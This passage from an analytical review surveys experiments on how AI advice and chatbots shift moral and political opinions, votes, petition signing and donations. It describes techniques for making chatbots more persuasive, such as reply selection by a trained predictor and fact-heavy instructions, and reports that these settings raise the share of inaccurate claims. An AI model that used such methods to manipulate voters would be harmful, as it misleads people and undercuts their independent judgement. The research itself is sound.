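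The bare recommendation also gave a reason, in effect, because it told people to choose the option that brought in more money, and the money is the main argument for that option. Most people can work out both sides of the laptop dilemma themselves, so an AI that spells them out adds little. A bare "vote yes" on the minimum wage leaves out much more, because Ana doesn't know how many jobs are at risk. In Jones and colleagues' factual puzzles, where participants also lacked something they needed, full conversations were much more persuasive than bare hints.

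### Deference or a quick check

Landes and colleagues conclude that people check whether advice seems good enough and defer to it if it does. The people who read about the squirrels applied that check and rejected the advice. This counts against the strongest version of the escape explanation, in which people welcome any advice, however badly argued. Krügel and colleagues had tested advice with no argument, but not advice with a ridiculous one.

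It is less certain that the people who accepted the advice were deferring to the AI, since neither the source's name nor its record changed how far answers shifted in these studies. People may have been responding simply to an option being recommended, which can make it seem more acceptable or bring its advantages to mind. Researchers could test this by telling participants that a coin toss had picked the recommendation. If answers shifted just as far, "deference" would be the wrong word. None of the three studies included such a condition. Participants mostly denied that the AI's recommendation was a reason to change their answer, but their denials don't settle the matter because their answers did shift.

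The check is weak, whatever follows it. It screened out the text about squirrels but let through equally competent paragraphs for keeping and for breaking the promise to the uncle. A chatbot can write a decent paragraph for either side of Ana's ballot measure, so if she looks only for obvious flaws, she will tend to accept whichever one she gets.

### Advice that conflicts with people's values

Most people could go either way on the laptop dilemma. *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, from a laboratory at the Russian bank Sberbank, describes an experiment with 165 people in which the advice mostly contradicted accepted moral norms. In one group, each person joined a video call with six others who posed as fellow participants but worked for the researchers. All six gave the same answer to each dilemma, and the real participant answered after hearing four of them. Two more groups heard a robotic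 voice that they believed to be an AI. The voice gave one group only answers, and gave the other group answers with a sentence or two of moral philosophy.

On an index where lower scores mean more conformity, people scored 1.12 when responding to a human majority, 1.23 with an AI that gave reasons and 1.56 with an AI that gave none. The first two scores are too close to tell apart, but the AI without reasons clearly had less influence. The human majority changed people's private answers less than its score suggests. In that group, 56% of the answers people gave aloud differed from the ones they wrote down privately, compared with 3% in the group that heard the AI's reasons.

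The plausibility check may explain why advice without reasons failed in this experiment after succeeding in the others. An answer that offends a person's moral sense looks like a mistake, and some people who had heard the answers without reasons said in interviews that the AI needed more training. A short justification may be enough to make the same answer look thought through. The experiment is only modest evidence for this, with about 40 people in each group, but it suggests that reasons matter more when advice goes against people's convictions.

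People don't always want an adviser that agrees with them. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, used a questionnaire to find out which of two competing values mattered more to each of 121 people, and then offered them three AI advisers. One dilemma was whether to go to a close friend's birthday party or stay at home to prepare for a presentation at work. If the person cared more about friends than about achievement, the advisers' answers were as follows:

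- Go to the party, because being there shows that you care.
- Go to the party, because turning up is good for your reputation.
- Stay at home, because you will be a better friend in the long run if you don't overextend yourself.

In 40% of choices, participants picked the adviser that shared their value but recommended against the option usually associated with it. They picked the adviser that matched both the value and the option 31% of the time, and the one that matched only the option 29% of the time. This mildly eases the worry that people will prefer sycophantic advisers, but the researchers inferred which option each person favoured from the questionnaire, so some people who seemed to choose a dissenting adviser may have agreed with it. Choosing an adviser is also different from following its advice, and even more different from letting it decide. When participants could turn down all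 three advisers, 12% did so for advice and 38% did so when the AI would act on their behalf.

### Conversations with money at stake

Most of these experiments used imaginary dilemmas and fixed advice. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) used live conversations and real money. Participants entered a lottery for £97 and decided how much of the prize they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Some discussed the decision with GPT-5.5, some with another participant, and others decided alone.

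This time people rated the AI as more trustworthy than the human adviser, and its advice as more convincing, both by about 0.9 standard deviations. The difference from Myers and Everett probably has a lot to do with who the human adviser was. Their participants read about a human expert, whereas these participants chatted with a stranger who wrote about 65 words, compared with the AI's 525.

Although people rated the AI better, they donated an average of £26 after talking to it, £28 after talking to a person and £30 after talking to nobody. Maier and colleagues found no clear difference between these amounts, but their evidence that AI advice had the same effect as no advice was weak.

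These results do not show that people ignore an AI when money is involved, because following its advice often meant carrying on as planned. The AI endorsed what the participant already planned to do in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers. When it suggested an amount, the average was £37, almost the same as the human advisers' £36. The model adapted to the user in these conversations, but when the researchers asked it to make the decision itself, it gave away the full £97 in all 20 trials. In the experiments where AI advice had a large effect on people, the researchers had decided in advance which side the AI would take.

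### From private dilemmas to public policy

Abortion and gun control differ from personal dilemmas such as selling a laptop to an uncle, because many people already have an answer and their party has given them one too. Advice that contradicts that answer may immediately fail the plausibility check, as the bare answers in the Sberbank experiment seem to have done. People with firm values may also be less likely to ask for advice. Park and colleagues divided their participants into three groups by how strongly they preferred one value over its rival. In the group with the weakest preferences, 5% declined to consult any AI adviser, compared with 17% in the group with the strongest. This was an exploratory analysis of a small sample, but it suggests that AI moral advice will have most influence on political questions where people feel torn or have not yet taken a side.

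An AI might also affect policy views without discussing policy. Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, built one chatbot that argued from moral rules and another that argued from consequences. After people discussed 20 dilemmas with one of the chatbots, their judgements shifted toward its principles. Two weeks later, the two groups' judgements still differed by 0.5 to 0.7 standard deviations when they answered the same dilemmas alone, though some people may have remembered their earlier answers.

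In a second experiment, 274 Americans discussed the dilemmas with one of the chatbots or considered them alone, then rated 11 proposed policies, including mandatory vaccination and restrictions on firearms. Lyu and colleagues report that the rule-based chatbot lowered people's intention to vote for all 11 by making them more rule-minded, while the other chatbot had no such effect. The researchers estimated these indirect effects by multiplying how much the chatbot raised rule-mindedness by how strongly rule-mindedness was associated with opposition to each policy. The second figure is only a correlation. Some people may be rule-minded and oppose abortion because of their religion, and the calculation would attribute part of their opposition to the chatbot. The experiment is therefore much better evidence that a chatbot can change how people judge dilemmas than that it can change how they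 vote.

The distrust of utilitarian advice may not carry over to politics unchanged either. Myers and Everett describe an experiment with 23,000 people in 22 countries during the Covid-19 pandemic. Participants had less trust in leaders who supported compulsory tracing devices to slow the virus, but more trust in leaders who would send medicine wherever in the world it did the most good. Both positions are utilitarian, but the first harms people and the second treats everyone's interests equally. Voters could react either way to a chatbot that recommends a higher minimum wage because the gains exceed the losses, depending on whether they see the 20,000 lost jobs as a harm done to some workers for the benefit of others or as a loss weighed fairly against the gains.

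## How far can a conversation with an AI change political opinions?

In most of the moral experiments, the AI gave a fixed recommendation of a few sentences. Researchers who study political persuasion usually have people talk live with a chatbot instructed to persuade them, so it can answer objections and keep producing new arguments. The effects they measure can therefore include some deference to the AI.

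### The standard experiment

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, report three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with statements about a political issue on a scale from 0 to 100, before and after a text conversation with a language model instructed to argue for a particular position. A control group gave the same ratings without a persuasive conversation. The experiments covered 707 issues and 19 models. People could stop after two exchanges and still collect their fee, but on average they stayed for seven exchanges and nine minutes.

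The persuasive effect is the difference between the two groups at the end:

effect = average final agreement after persuasion − average final agreement in the control group

Suppose average agreement with a higher minimum wage starts at 50 in both groups, then rises to 61 among people who talked with the persuasive chatbot and to 52 in the control group. The chatbot's effect is 9 percentage points rather than 11, because the control group moved 2 points without hearing any arguments.

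The average effect across the conditions the researchers tested was 9.4 points. Among people who initially disagreed with the model's position, it was 15.2 points.

In the UK, OpenAI's GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in conversation than in a 200-word message, and the larger GPT-4.5 was 52% more persuasive. But Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found no clear advantage for interactive messages over a generic one in two American studies. The UK advantage was only about 3 points, so a small experiment could miss it.

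### Model size, training and instructions

Hackenburg and colleagues studied what makes one chatbot more persuasive than another. Larger models were somewhat more persuasive, with each tenfold increase in the computing power used for training adding about 1.6 points to a model's persuasive effect. OpenAI had trained two versions of GPT-4o differently in the final stages, and their effects differed by 3.5 points even though they were probably the same size. That is a bigger difference than the researchers would expect from a hundredfold increase in computing power.

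The researchers also trained models specifically to persuade. The method that worked best used a second model, trained on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, and the second model picked the one it predicted would be most persuasive. This added 2.3 points for models that anyone can download, but only 0.6 points for commercial models. It raised the effect of one small downloadable model from about 6 points to about 9, which made it at least as persuasive as the older version of GPT-4o. A campaign therefore doesn't need the most advanced model to build a persuasive chatbot.

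Personalisation added even less. Some chatbots received the participant's first rating and their reasons for it, and others were trained using that information and details such as age, gender and party. The average gain was 0.4 points, and no method added more than 1 point.

Instructions had a larger effect. A model instructed only to be as persuasive as possible moved people 8.3 points, and one instructed to supply facts and evidence moved them 10.6. Two techniques that human campaigners use did worse than the basic instruction: moral reframing, which presents a policy in terms of the listener's moral values, and deep canvassing, which relies on sympathetic listening and personal stories.

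### AI against human persuaders

Until recently, it was unclear whether AI is more persuasive than people. *A meta-analysis of the persuasive power of large language models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled 12 comparisons from seven studies with 17,422 participants. The average difference was a negligible 0.02 standard deviations in favour of AI.

The results behind that average varied widely, and the evidence was already becoming outdated. The search for studies ended in May 2025. Five of the 12 comparisons used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, and seven used a single written message instead of a conversation. When Hölbling and colleagues analysed model, format and topic together, AI's advantage over human persuaders was larger in conversations than in single messages. But the same analysis also ranked GPT-3 above GPT-4, and 12 results are too few to estimate five differences reliably.

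*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) used newer models and much better human persuaders. Its four experiments included 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, who did not know whether their partner was a human or an AI. The human persuaders in the first experiment included 56 elite debaters. All had reached at least the semifinals of a leading international contest, and four were world champions.

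The researchers gave the debaters most of the advantages they could. The debaters chose the ten policy positions that everyone would argue for, had three weeks' notice, and did about eight hours of paid research each. The best could win £1,000. Other human persuaders were random members of the public, the winners of a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants, and professional canvassers from a fundraising firm.

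| Human persuaders | Their effect | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |

AI also converted more opponents. Among people who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking with an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking with a human, depending on which group of humans they talked with. Some people would probably have switched sides even after an unrelated chat, because their answers vary a little from one moment to the next. That would affect all the groups, so the gap between AI and humans is more informative than the 48%.

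Forty-three of the debaters then came back for coaching, in which they could talk with the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and made 54% more factual claims, but gained only about 1 point, which could be due to chance. They were still 4.1 points behind the AI in the same experiment.

The gap closed when the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' message length and speed. In the first experiment, the debaters took 95 seconds to write a message of about 54 words, while the AI wrote 294 words in less than a second. With the limits in place, the estimated difference between the AI and the coached debaters was 0.0 points, with a margin of error of less than 2 points either way.

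All of these conversations were by text and between strangers. A friend Ana has trusted for years, or someone talking to her face to face, might persuade her more than a world champion debater would.

### Volume of information

The tie suggests that the AI's advantage came from how much it could say rather than from greater skill at arguing. It made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 under the limits. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasive effect. After accounting for the number of claims, Hackenburg and colleagues found no clear difference in persuasive effect between AI and humans.

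The earlier UK experiments had similar results. Persuasion was about 0.3 points higher for each additional claim, and chatbots told to use facts made the most claims and were the most persuasive. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) reports that in the American, Canadian and Polish election experiments by Hause Lin and colleagues, chatbots became far less persuasive when the researchers stopped them from using facts.

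None of this perfectly isolates the effect of the number of claims, because the limits on the AI also changed the length of its messages and the wait between them. But people's ratings of their conversations fit the explanation. The limits lowered ratings of how strong the arguments were and how much people had learned by about 12 points each, but ratings of enjoyment and of feeling understood by only 6 or 7. The number of claims also predicted persuasion better than the number of words did.

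The data can't separate three possible explanations for why more claims persuade people. Each claim might add a little to the case, or a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that matters to a particular listener. People might also take the number of claims as a sign that the case is strong, without weighing them.

If Ana talked with one of these chatbots about the minimum wage, most of its claims would probably concern facts and forecasts, such as what happened to jobs in states that raised theirs. The chatbot could change her vote by changing her forecast without changing *w*, the weight she gives to lost dollars. But it could also change the weight by leaving things out. Ana might give the losses less weight without noticing if the chatbot made 25 claims about how low-paid families would benefit and none about the people who would lose their jobs. The standard experiment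 records only how much people agree with the policy, so it can't distinguish a change in forecast from a change in weight.

### Persuasion and accuracy

Hackenburg and colleagues used an AI model with web search to check 466,769 claims from their 2025 experiments. The model rated 81% of the claims as accurate, and its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample.

However, the settings that made chatbots more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. When instructed to use facts, the newer version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, and 62% of them were accurate. With other instructions, it made fewer than 10, and 78% were accurate. Selecting the most persuasive replies also lowered the accuracy of the downloadable models, though only by about 2 points.

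The researchers also estimated that combining the most persuasive model, training, instructions and personalisation would produce an effect of 15.9 points overall, and 26.5 points among people who disagreed at the start. Chatbots with these settings made 22.1 claims per conversation, and 29.7% of them were inaccurate. The average chatbot made 5.6 claims, of which 16% were inaccurate. Someone who talked with the most persuasive kind would therefore hear between six and seven inaccurate claims instead of about one, and about three times as many accurate claims.

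False claims don't seem to be more persuasive than true ones. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make up information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. David Rand, who worked on both these and the election experiments, thinks that a chatbot pushed to keep producing facts eventually runs out of true ones. If so, the model makes false claims because it makes so many claims, and a developer might be able to reduce the inaccuracy without making the model less persuasive. One training method in the 2025 experiments did raise accuracy by about 5 points with no loss of persuasion.

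Listeners are poor at noticing when a persuader makes false claims. In the 2026 experiments, the share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost unrelated to whether the listener felt that their partner had lied or made things up. People also felt they had learned as much from false claims as from true ones. Similarly, participants in the study by Jones and colleagues rarely adjusted to a misleading AI unless someone showed them the right answers. A conversation containing only true claims can also mislead people if the claims all favour one side.

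### Issues, candidates and firm opinions

Most of these results concern policies, and people may hold their views of politicians more firmly. Lin and colleagues tested this before the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 national elections in Canada and Poland. In the US experiment, people exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump, according to Vargiu and Nai's *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (2025). Lin and colleagues also ran an experiment on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, with about 500 people according to Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion*.

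| Topic and group | Participants in the experiment | Average shift |
|---|---|---|
| US president: likely Trump voters, toward Harris | About 2,300 | 3.9 points |
| US president: likely Harris voters, toward Trump | About 2,300 | 1.5 points |
| Canadian election: opposition voters | 1,530 | About 10 points |
| Polish election: opposition voters | 2,118 | About 10 points |
| Massachusetts ballot measure | About 500 | 10 points or more |
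| UK policies: people who disagreed at first | 76,977 | 15.2 points |

Even the American effects on candidates are large by campaign standards. Waldron reports that the shift toward Harris was roughly four times the effect of traditional advertisements in the previous two presidential elections. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), the participants also knew that the AI would try to persuade them, and *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that such warnings can weaken the effect.

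The Canadian and Polish results show that opinions of candidates are not always hard to change. A better explanation for the small American effects is that almost all Americans had a settled view of Trump by late summer 2024, while few people in Massachusetts had thought as much about psychedelics. Scientific American reports that the people who knew least about politics were the easiest to persuade, which fits this explanation.

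The UK effects may also be larger than a chatbot would achieve on the most divisive issues. For part of their 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues chose issues with moderate public support, so that opinions could move in either direction. In the 2026 experiments, the debaters chose the positions they thought they could argue best, and the AI argued for the same ones.

Opponents moved furthest in most of these experiments, partly because they had more room to move. Someone who rates a policy at 20 can move up by 80 points, while someone who already rates it at 90 can move up by only 10. Opposing a policy is also different from feeling strongly about it, so these results don't show that strong opposition is easy to overcome.

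Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, come closer to measuring firmness. They had a chatbot argue against American voters' existing views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. One openly persuasive conversation moved people by 0.36 standard deviations on average. People whose first answers were further from the middle of the scale may have moved less, but this depended on the method of analysis. People who had supported the payment moved further than those who had opposed it (0.42 against 0.22).

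*A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025) describes conversations between 336 people and chatbots that argued from political values. Moderates who were open to other people's arguments seemed easier to convince, while some people with more extreme views became more entrenched when the chatbot disagreed. These observations come from an exploratory reading of the conversations, so they are weak evidence about how common such entrenchment is.

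However, chatbots have changed some beliefs that look very firm. Velez and colleagues cite a review of nine trials in which conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 0.45 standard deviations on average. But a conspiracy theory is a claim about what happened, so evidence can count directly against it. Facts are a much weaker challenge to someone who opposes a minimum wage because they think the state should not interfere in private contracts.

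### From an average shift to people who change sides

A 10-point effect does not mean that 10% of people changed sides, because the average doesn't show who moved or where they started. Suppose 1,000 people rate Ana's ballot measure from 0 to 100, and anyone above 50 will vote for it. Half support it, with a rating of 75, and half oppose it. After they all talk with a chatbot that argues for it, the average rating rises by 8 points. The table shows four ways this could happen.

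| How people's ratings change | Average shift | People who change sides |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone moves up 8 points; 100 opponents started at 45 and 400 at 20 | 8 points | 100 |
| Everyone moves up 8 points; 20 opponents started at 45 and 480 at 20 | 8 points | 20 |
| 160 opponents move from 20 to 70, and nobody else moves | 8 points | 160 |
| All 500 supporters move from 75 to 91, and nobody else moves | 8 points | 0 |

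The number of votes the chatbot wins for the measure depends on how many people started just below 50 and, if people move by different amounts, on whether the ones who moved were opponents. The same average effect could add anywhere from no votes to 160, so researchers have to look at each person's answers or ask people how they would vote.

Velez and colleagues found that a conversation with a chatbot about universal basic income moved people's opinions by 0.49 points on a five-point scale, or about 12% of the scale's range. They then treated answers to one question, about a payment of $1,500 a month, as votes on a hypothetical ballot measure. The conversation shifted these votes by 21 percentage points toward the chatbot's side, a much larger change than the shift on the scale might suggest.

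Among 1,000 voters, a shift of 21 points means the chatbot's side gains a net 210 people. It could win 210 and lose none, or win 250 and lose 40. Velez and colleagues counted neutral answers as votes against the payment, so a supporter who became neutral counted as a lost vote, but an opponent who became neutral did not affect the figure.

In the election experiments, the two measures were closer together. Rand said in The Star's *Studies* (2025) that about one in ten participants in Canada and Poland switched their stated vote, compared with about one in 25 in the United States. He added that voting intentions are not the same as votes. Argyle, who did not work on the experiments, said in Science News's *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* that the chatbots in the American experiments mostly made people feel warmer toward the other candidate without changing their view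 of their own candidate.

These numbers also apply only if the conversation takes place. Researchers paid people to talk about politics with a chatbot, which few people do for long in ordinary life. When Velez and colleagues slipped arguments into everyday chats for eight weeks, the effect was only about a tenth as large.

### How long the effects last

Much of the effect fades within a month. In the 2025 UK experiments, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again a month later. Vargiu and Nai report that about a third of the effect remained after a month in the American election experiment.

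The longest follow-up comes from the 2026 comparison with human experts. Hackenburg and colleagues asked 2,782 of the participants for their opinions again 5 to 10 months after the conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The AI's lead had fallen to 1.5 points.

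An effect that lasts for months is hard to explain as politeness toward the researchers, so at least some people seem to have changed their minds. Because the effect fades, timing matters in elections. A voter who talks with a persuasive chatbot the night before she votes may still be under nearly the whole effect at the polls, but if she talks with it in the spring and votes in November, most of the effect will probably have gone, unless she has more conversations in between. None of these follow-ups tested whether repeated conversations keep the effect going.

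### Signing petitions and giving money

Campaigns need people to act as well as agree. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) tested whether a chatbot could persuade people to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament, voting reform and the treatment of pigs on farms. Participants talked with the chatbot for about seven minutes and could then sign by giving their name and email address. The two experiments collected 17,950 responses from 14,779 people in the UK.

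A persuasive conversation raised the share of people who signed the petition by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second, compared with an unrelated conversation. In the first experiment, people who had the persuasive conversation also gave about £0.08 more of their study bonus to the organisation behind the petition.

Conversations that changed opinions more did not reliably produce more signatures. Across 15 combinations of AI model and instructions in the first experiment, the correlation between the two effects was 0.05, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect match. In the second experiment, it was 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies, but eight are too few for a precise estimate. Supplying facts about the issue was among the best strategies for changing opinions but the worst for getting signatures. It still raised signing by 16.2 points, compared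 with 23.7 points for a chatbot that could combine all the strategies.

These correlations compare strategies rather than people, so they don't show that someone who changes their mind is no more likely to sign. The strategies also produced similar numbers of signatures, which left little variation for their effects on opinion to predict. But the results are a good reason not to assume that the chatbot that changes opinions the most will also win the most votes.

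Hackenburg and colleagues found a likely explanation when they divided participants by their initial opinions. Opinions changed mostly among people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already had. An experiment that recorded only opinions would miss this effect on supporters. A chatbot could therefore win votes for Ana's ballot measure without changing anyone's mind, if it got supporters to vote who would otherwise have stayed home.

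AI was also better than professionals at raising money. In the last of the 2026 experiments on human experts, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Canvassers whose firm had raised money for the charity for seven years increased the average donation by about 7 pence, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by about 21 pence. When Hackenburg and colleagues offered the same people another £1 four and a half months later, neither kind of conversation had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

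## Do people yield to the AI as a source or to its arguments?

Most experiments on political persuasion can't distinguish the effect of an AI's arguments from deference to the AI. A source test, which changes only the author's name, can help separate the two.

### One message under three names

*Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2026) applied this test to 1,601 Americans in 2024. GPT-4o wrote messages in favour of four proposals, on geoengineering (deliberately altering the climate), drug imports, pay for college athletes and the legal liability of social media platforms. Each participant rated one proposal from 0 to 100 before and after reading the message about it. Some read that an "expert AI model" had generated the message, others read that a human policy expert had written it, and the rest saw no author named.

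Participants' views moved by 9.74 points on average, and the message's stated source made little difference. The message moved people 1.0 point less when it was attributed to the AI than when it was attributed to the human expert, and 0.1 points more than when no source was given. Both differences could easily be due to chance, even though about nine in ten people who were told a source believed it.

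If people had been deferring to the AI, the message should have lost some of its effect without the AI's name on it. Allowing for the margin of error, adding the name changed the effect by between −1.7 and +2.0 points, so the name contributed at most about a fifth of the shift. Believing that an AI wrote the message could matter slightly more than that, because 31% of the people who saw no name guessed that an AI was the author. Adding the name raised that share to 95%, a difference of 64 percentage points, so the belief could account for up to 2.0/0.64, or about 3 points. Most of the shift would still have come from something else.

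Readers may have been persuaded by something other than good reasons. Gallegos and colleagues had GPT-4o use evidence and endorsements from experts, so a reader could have deferred to those experts regardless of who wrote the message. Readers may also have taken fluent writing as a sign of competence. Because every group read an argument, the experiment can't show how much naming the AI as the source would add to a bare "vote yes", which gives a reader little else to go on. Experiments on moral advice have had conflicting results on whether advice without reasons works as well as advice with them.

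Gallegos and colleagues also chose proposals that few people argue about, to make persuasion likely. People may care less about who is speaking when they don't see an issue as a fight between two sides. The sample was large enough to detect a 3-point difference between the AI and the human expert, but the study could have missed a smaller one. Among participants who believed the label, the AI's message did 1.8 points worse than the expert's, a difference close to the usual threshold for statistical significance.

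### Conversations under a false name

Three other teams ran the source test with live conversations. In Boissin, Costello and colleagues' *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (2025), *Artificial Influence?* and Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues' *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (2026), a language model argued against a false or unsupported belief the participant held. The researchers told some participants their partner was an AI and others that it was a person.

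| Experiment | Beliefs | Supposed partner | Effect of the name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boissin and colleagues | Conspiracy theories and other unfounded beliefs | An AI or an "expert" | No detectable difference |
| *Artificial Influence?* | False or unsupported beliefs of Democrats and Republicans | ChatGPT, an expert or a fellow participant | The expert was more persuasive than the fellow participant; ChatGPT was not |
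| Ballot and colleagues | Covid-19 conspiracy theories | An AI, or a student, journalist or trainee social worker | Belief fell 7.9 points more than in a control group with the AI, and 13.8 points more with the human |

In none of the three studies did labeling the chatbot as an AI make the conversation more persuasive than labeling it as a human. If people gave AI special authority, these comparisons should have shown it. *Artificial Influence?* did find some deference to human experts, since the same chatbot was more persuasive when people believed it was one.

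The experiments disagree about whether identifying a source as an AI makes it less persuasive. Boissin and colleagues did not explicitly tell participants that their "expert" was human. In comments afterwards, 45% of the expert group clearly took their partner for a person and 21% suspected an AI, which may have weakened the comparison. However, excluding those who suspected an AI did not change the result.

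Ballot and colleagues had expected the AI to do better because people would see it as neutral, but participants rated it as less neutral than the supposed human. They suggest that people are more careful about sources when a topic affects their health, and that attitudes to chatbots had become more negative since the earlier experiment. They also excluded 87 people who doubted that their human partner was real. These people had started with similar beliefs to everyone else, but excluding them may have left a more trusting group to compare with the AI group.

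All these conversations concerned factual claims. In the commentary *Can ChatGPT Change Your Mind?*, Goel (2025), one of the researchers behind *Artificial Influence?*, says it is unclear whether AI can also shift attitudes based on values or identity, such as the view that there is too much immigration.

### Anonymous messages on divisive issues

Another approach is to vary who wrote the message without naming the author. Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts*, did this with 4,955 Americans, half of them Democrats and half Republicans. Participants read messages for or against vaccine mandates, deportations and the claim that US elections are rigged. GPT-4 wrote some of the messages and eight professional political consultants wrote the others.

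GPT-4's ordinary messages beat the consultants' by 3.0 points when arguing for a position and by 2.4 points when arguing against one. The AI's reputation can't explain this lead, because nobody told readers who wrote the messages. Readers also guessed poorly, as about 22% thought an AI had written GPT-4's messages and 25% thought the same of the consultants'.

All the consultants were Democrats, which makes GPT-4's lead over them less impressive. GPT-4 beat them only on messages that suit the political right, such as the case for deportations. When the consultants argued for positions they probably held, they were about as persuasive as GPT-4. That tie with professionals still shows that AI-written arguments can persuade people on divisive issues without being attributed to an AI.

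The researchers also had GPT-4 write in the style of a Democrat or a Republican, without naming a party. Matching the style to the reader's party made no reliable difference on average, although it added about 4 points to the effect of messages claiming that elections are rigged and of those opposing vaccine mandates. Readers recognised the intended party only 46% of the time, so this was a weak test of whether people follow an AI that appears to share their politics.

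### Warnings about bias and motives

The label experiments changed the author's name but gave people no new reason to trust or distrust that author. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, supplied a reason for distrust. Each of their 2,144 American participants held at least one belief that most academic economists reject, for example that tax cuts pay for themselves or that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. ChatGPT tried to talk them out of such a belief in three rounds of conversation.

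Before the conversation, some participants read that ChatGPT's training data leaned toward the party they opposed. A stronger version added true information about Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Democrats read about his $1 million donation to Donald Trump's inaugural fund, and Republicans read that he had once compared Trump to Hitler. Each group also saw a photograph of Altman with a politician from the other party.

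Agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a 0-to-4 scale without a warning and by 0.86 points with the stronger warning. The stronger warning thus reduced ChatGPT's effect by 28% (margin of error 16% to 40%), and the milder one reduced it by 23%. Among people who had held the belief strongly, the share who completely abandoned it fell from 34% to 22%.

The 28% of ChatGPT's influence that the warning removed can't all be counted as deference, because the warning gave people a reason to resist as well as removing a reason to trust. The transcripts suggest that people did resist. Those who had read the stronger warning wrote more and argued back more, and showed little sign of dismissing what ChatGPT said. Their belief about the source seems to have changed how hard they examined its arguments, which is different from accepting or rejecting a view because of who holds it. The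 remaining 72% can't be credited to the arguments alone either, since someone who suspects ChatGPT of bias may still assume that it knows more economics than they do.

*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) tested a warning that mentions no party. It said that language models can make honest mistakes, but also that someone can instruct them to persuade or manipulate, and that they may present only one side of an issue. In two experiments, 3,208 Americans then talked with a chatbot that usually argued against their view, on housing policy in the first experiment and on 15 political questions in the second.

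Orchinik and Rand estimate that the warning cut persuasion by 48%. When they pooled the same data in points, the reduction was 2.1 points, about a quarter of the average 8.4-point shift without a warning. The figures probably differ because the two methods give different weight to topics on which people barely moved. The warning reduced persuasion by both measures, and telling people which side the chatbot would take had no detectable further effect. General trust in AI hardly changed, so people seem to have become more careful in that conversation without turning against AI.

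The content of a warning probably matters. DiGiuseppe and Robison also tried a notice saying that AI systems may be biased despite their designers' efforts, and people who read it were persuaded more than people who read the partisan warnings. Unlike Orchinik and Rand's warning, which described a motive, this notice presented bias as unintended. People may forgive a source's mistakes more easily than its ulterior motives, though the two experiments also used different topics and chatbots. Many platforms warn only of unintended error, with a disclaimer that AI-generated information may mislead, according to *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*.

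### A neutral adviser or a campaign's tool

If suspicion about an AI's motives makes its arguments less persuasive, people might be more receptive to an AI that seems to have no motives than to a person. *Receptive to AI* (Lu, Tormala and Duhachek, 2025) reports four experiments on this idea with 2,116 participants. Within each experiment, everyone read the same message opposing their own view on universal healthcare, vaccination or gun control. Some thought an AI had written it, while others thought the author was a fellow participant, an expert, a social media influencer or an advocacy group.

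Participants rated the AI as less biased, better informed and less intent on persuading them than the other sources, even the expert. They also said they were more receptive to the AI's message than to the same message from the influencer or the advocacy group. After reading about gun control, they felt slightly warmer toward people on the other side if they thought an AI had written the message. Tormala's explanation, in Walsh's *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* (2025), is that when someone from the other side tries to convince us, we assume they are uninformed and just want to win.

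These results mostly concern how people felt about the message. Lu and colleagues have only preliminary evidence that it changed more minds, and Gallegos and colleagues point out that people's ratings of political messages don't reliably track how persuasive the messages are. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, people who thought they had debated an AI moved further toward their opponent's position than people who thought they had debated a human. But they guessed after the debate, and people who have just lost an argument may be more comfortable thinking they lost to a machine.

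It is hard for an AI to appear neutral when a campaign is using it. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) asked 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in the UK to name an issue they cared about. Participants then imagined that a campaign on the other side of that issue had contacted them. The contact came from either a human or a chatbot, and its aim was either to inform or to persuade.

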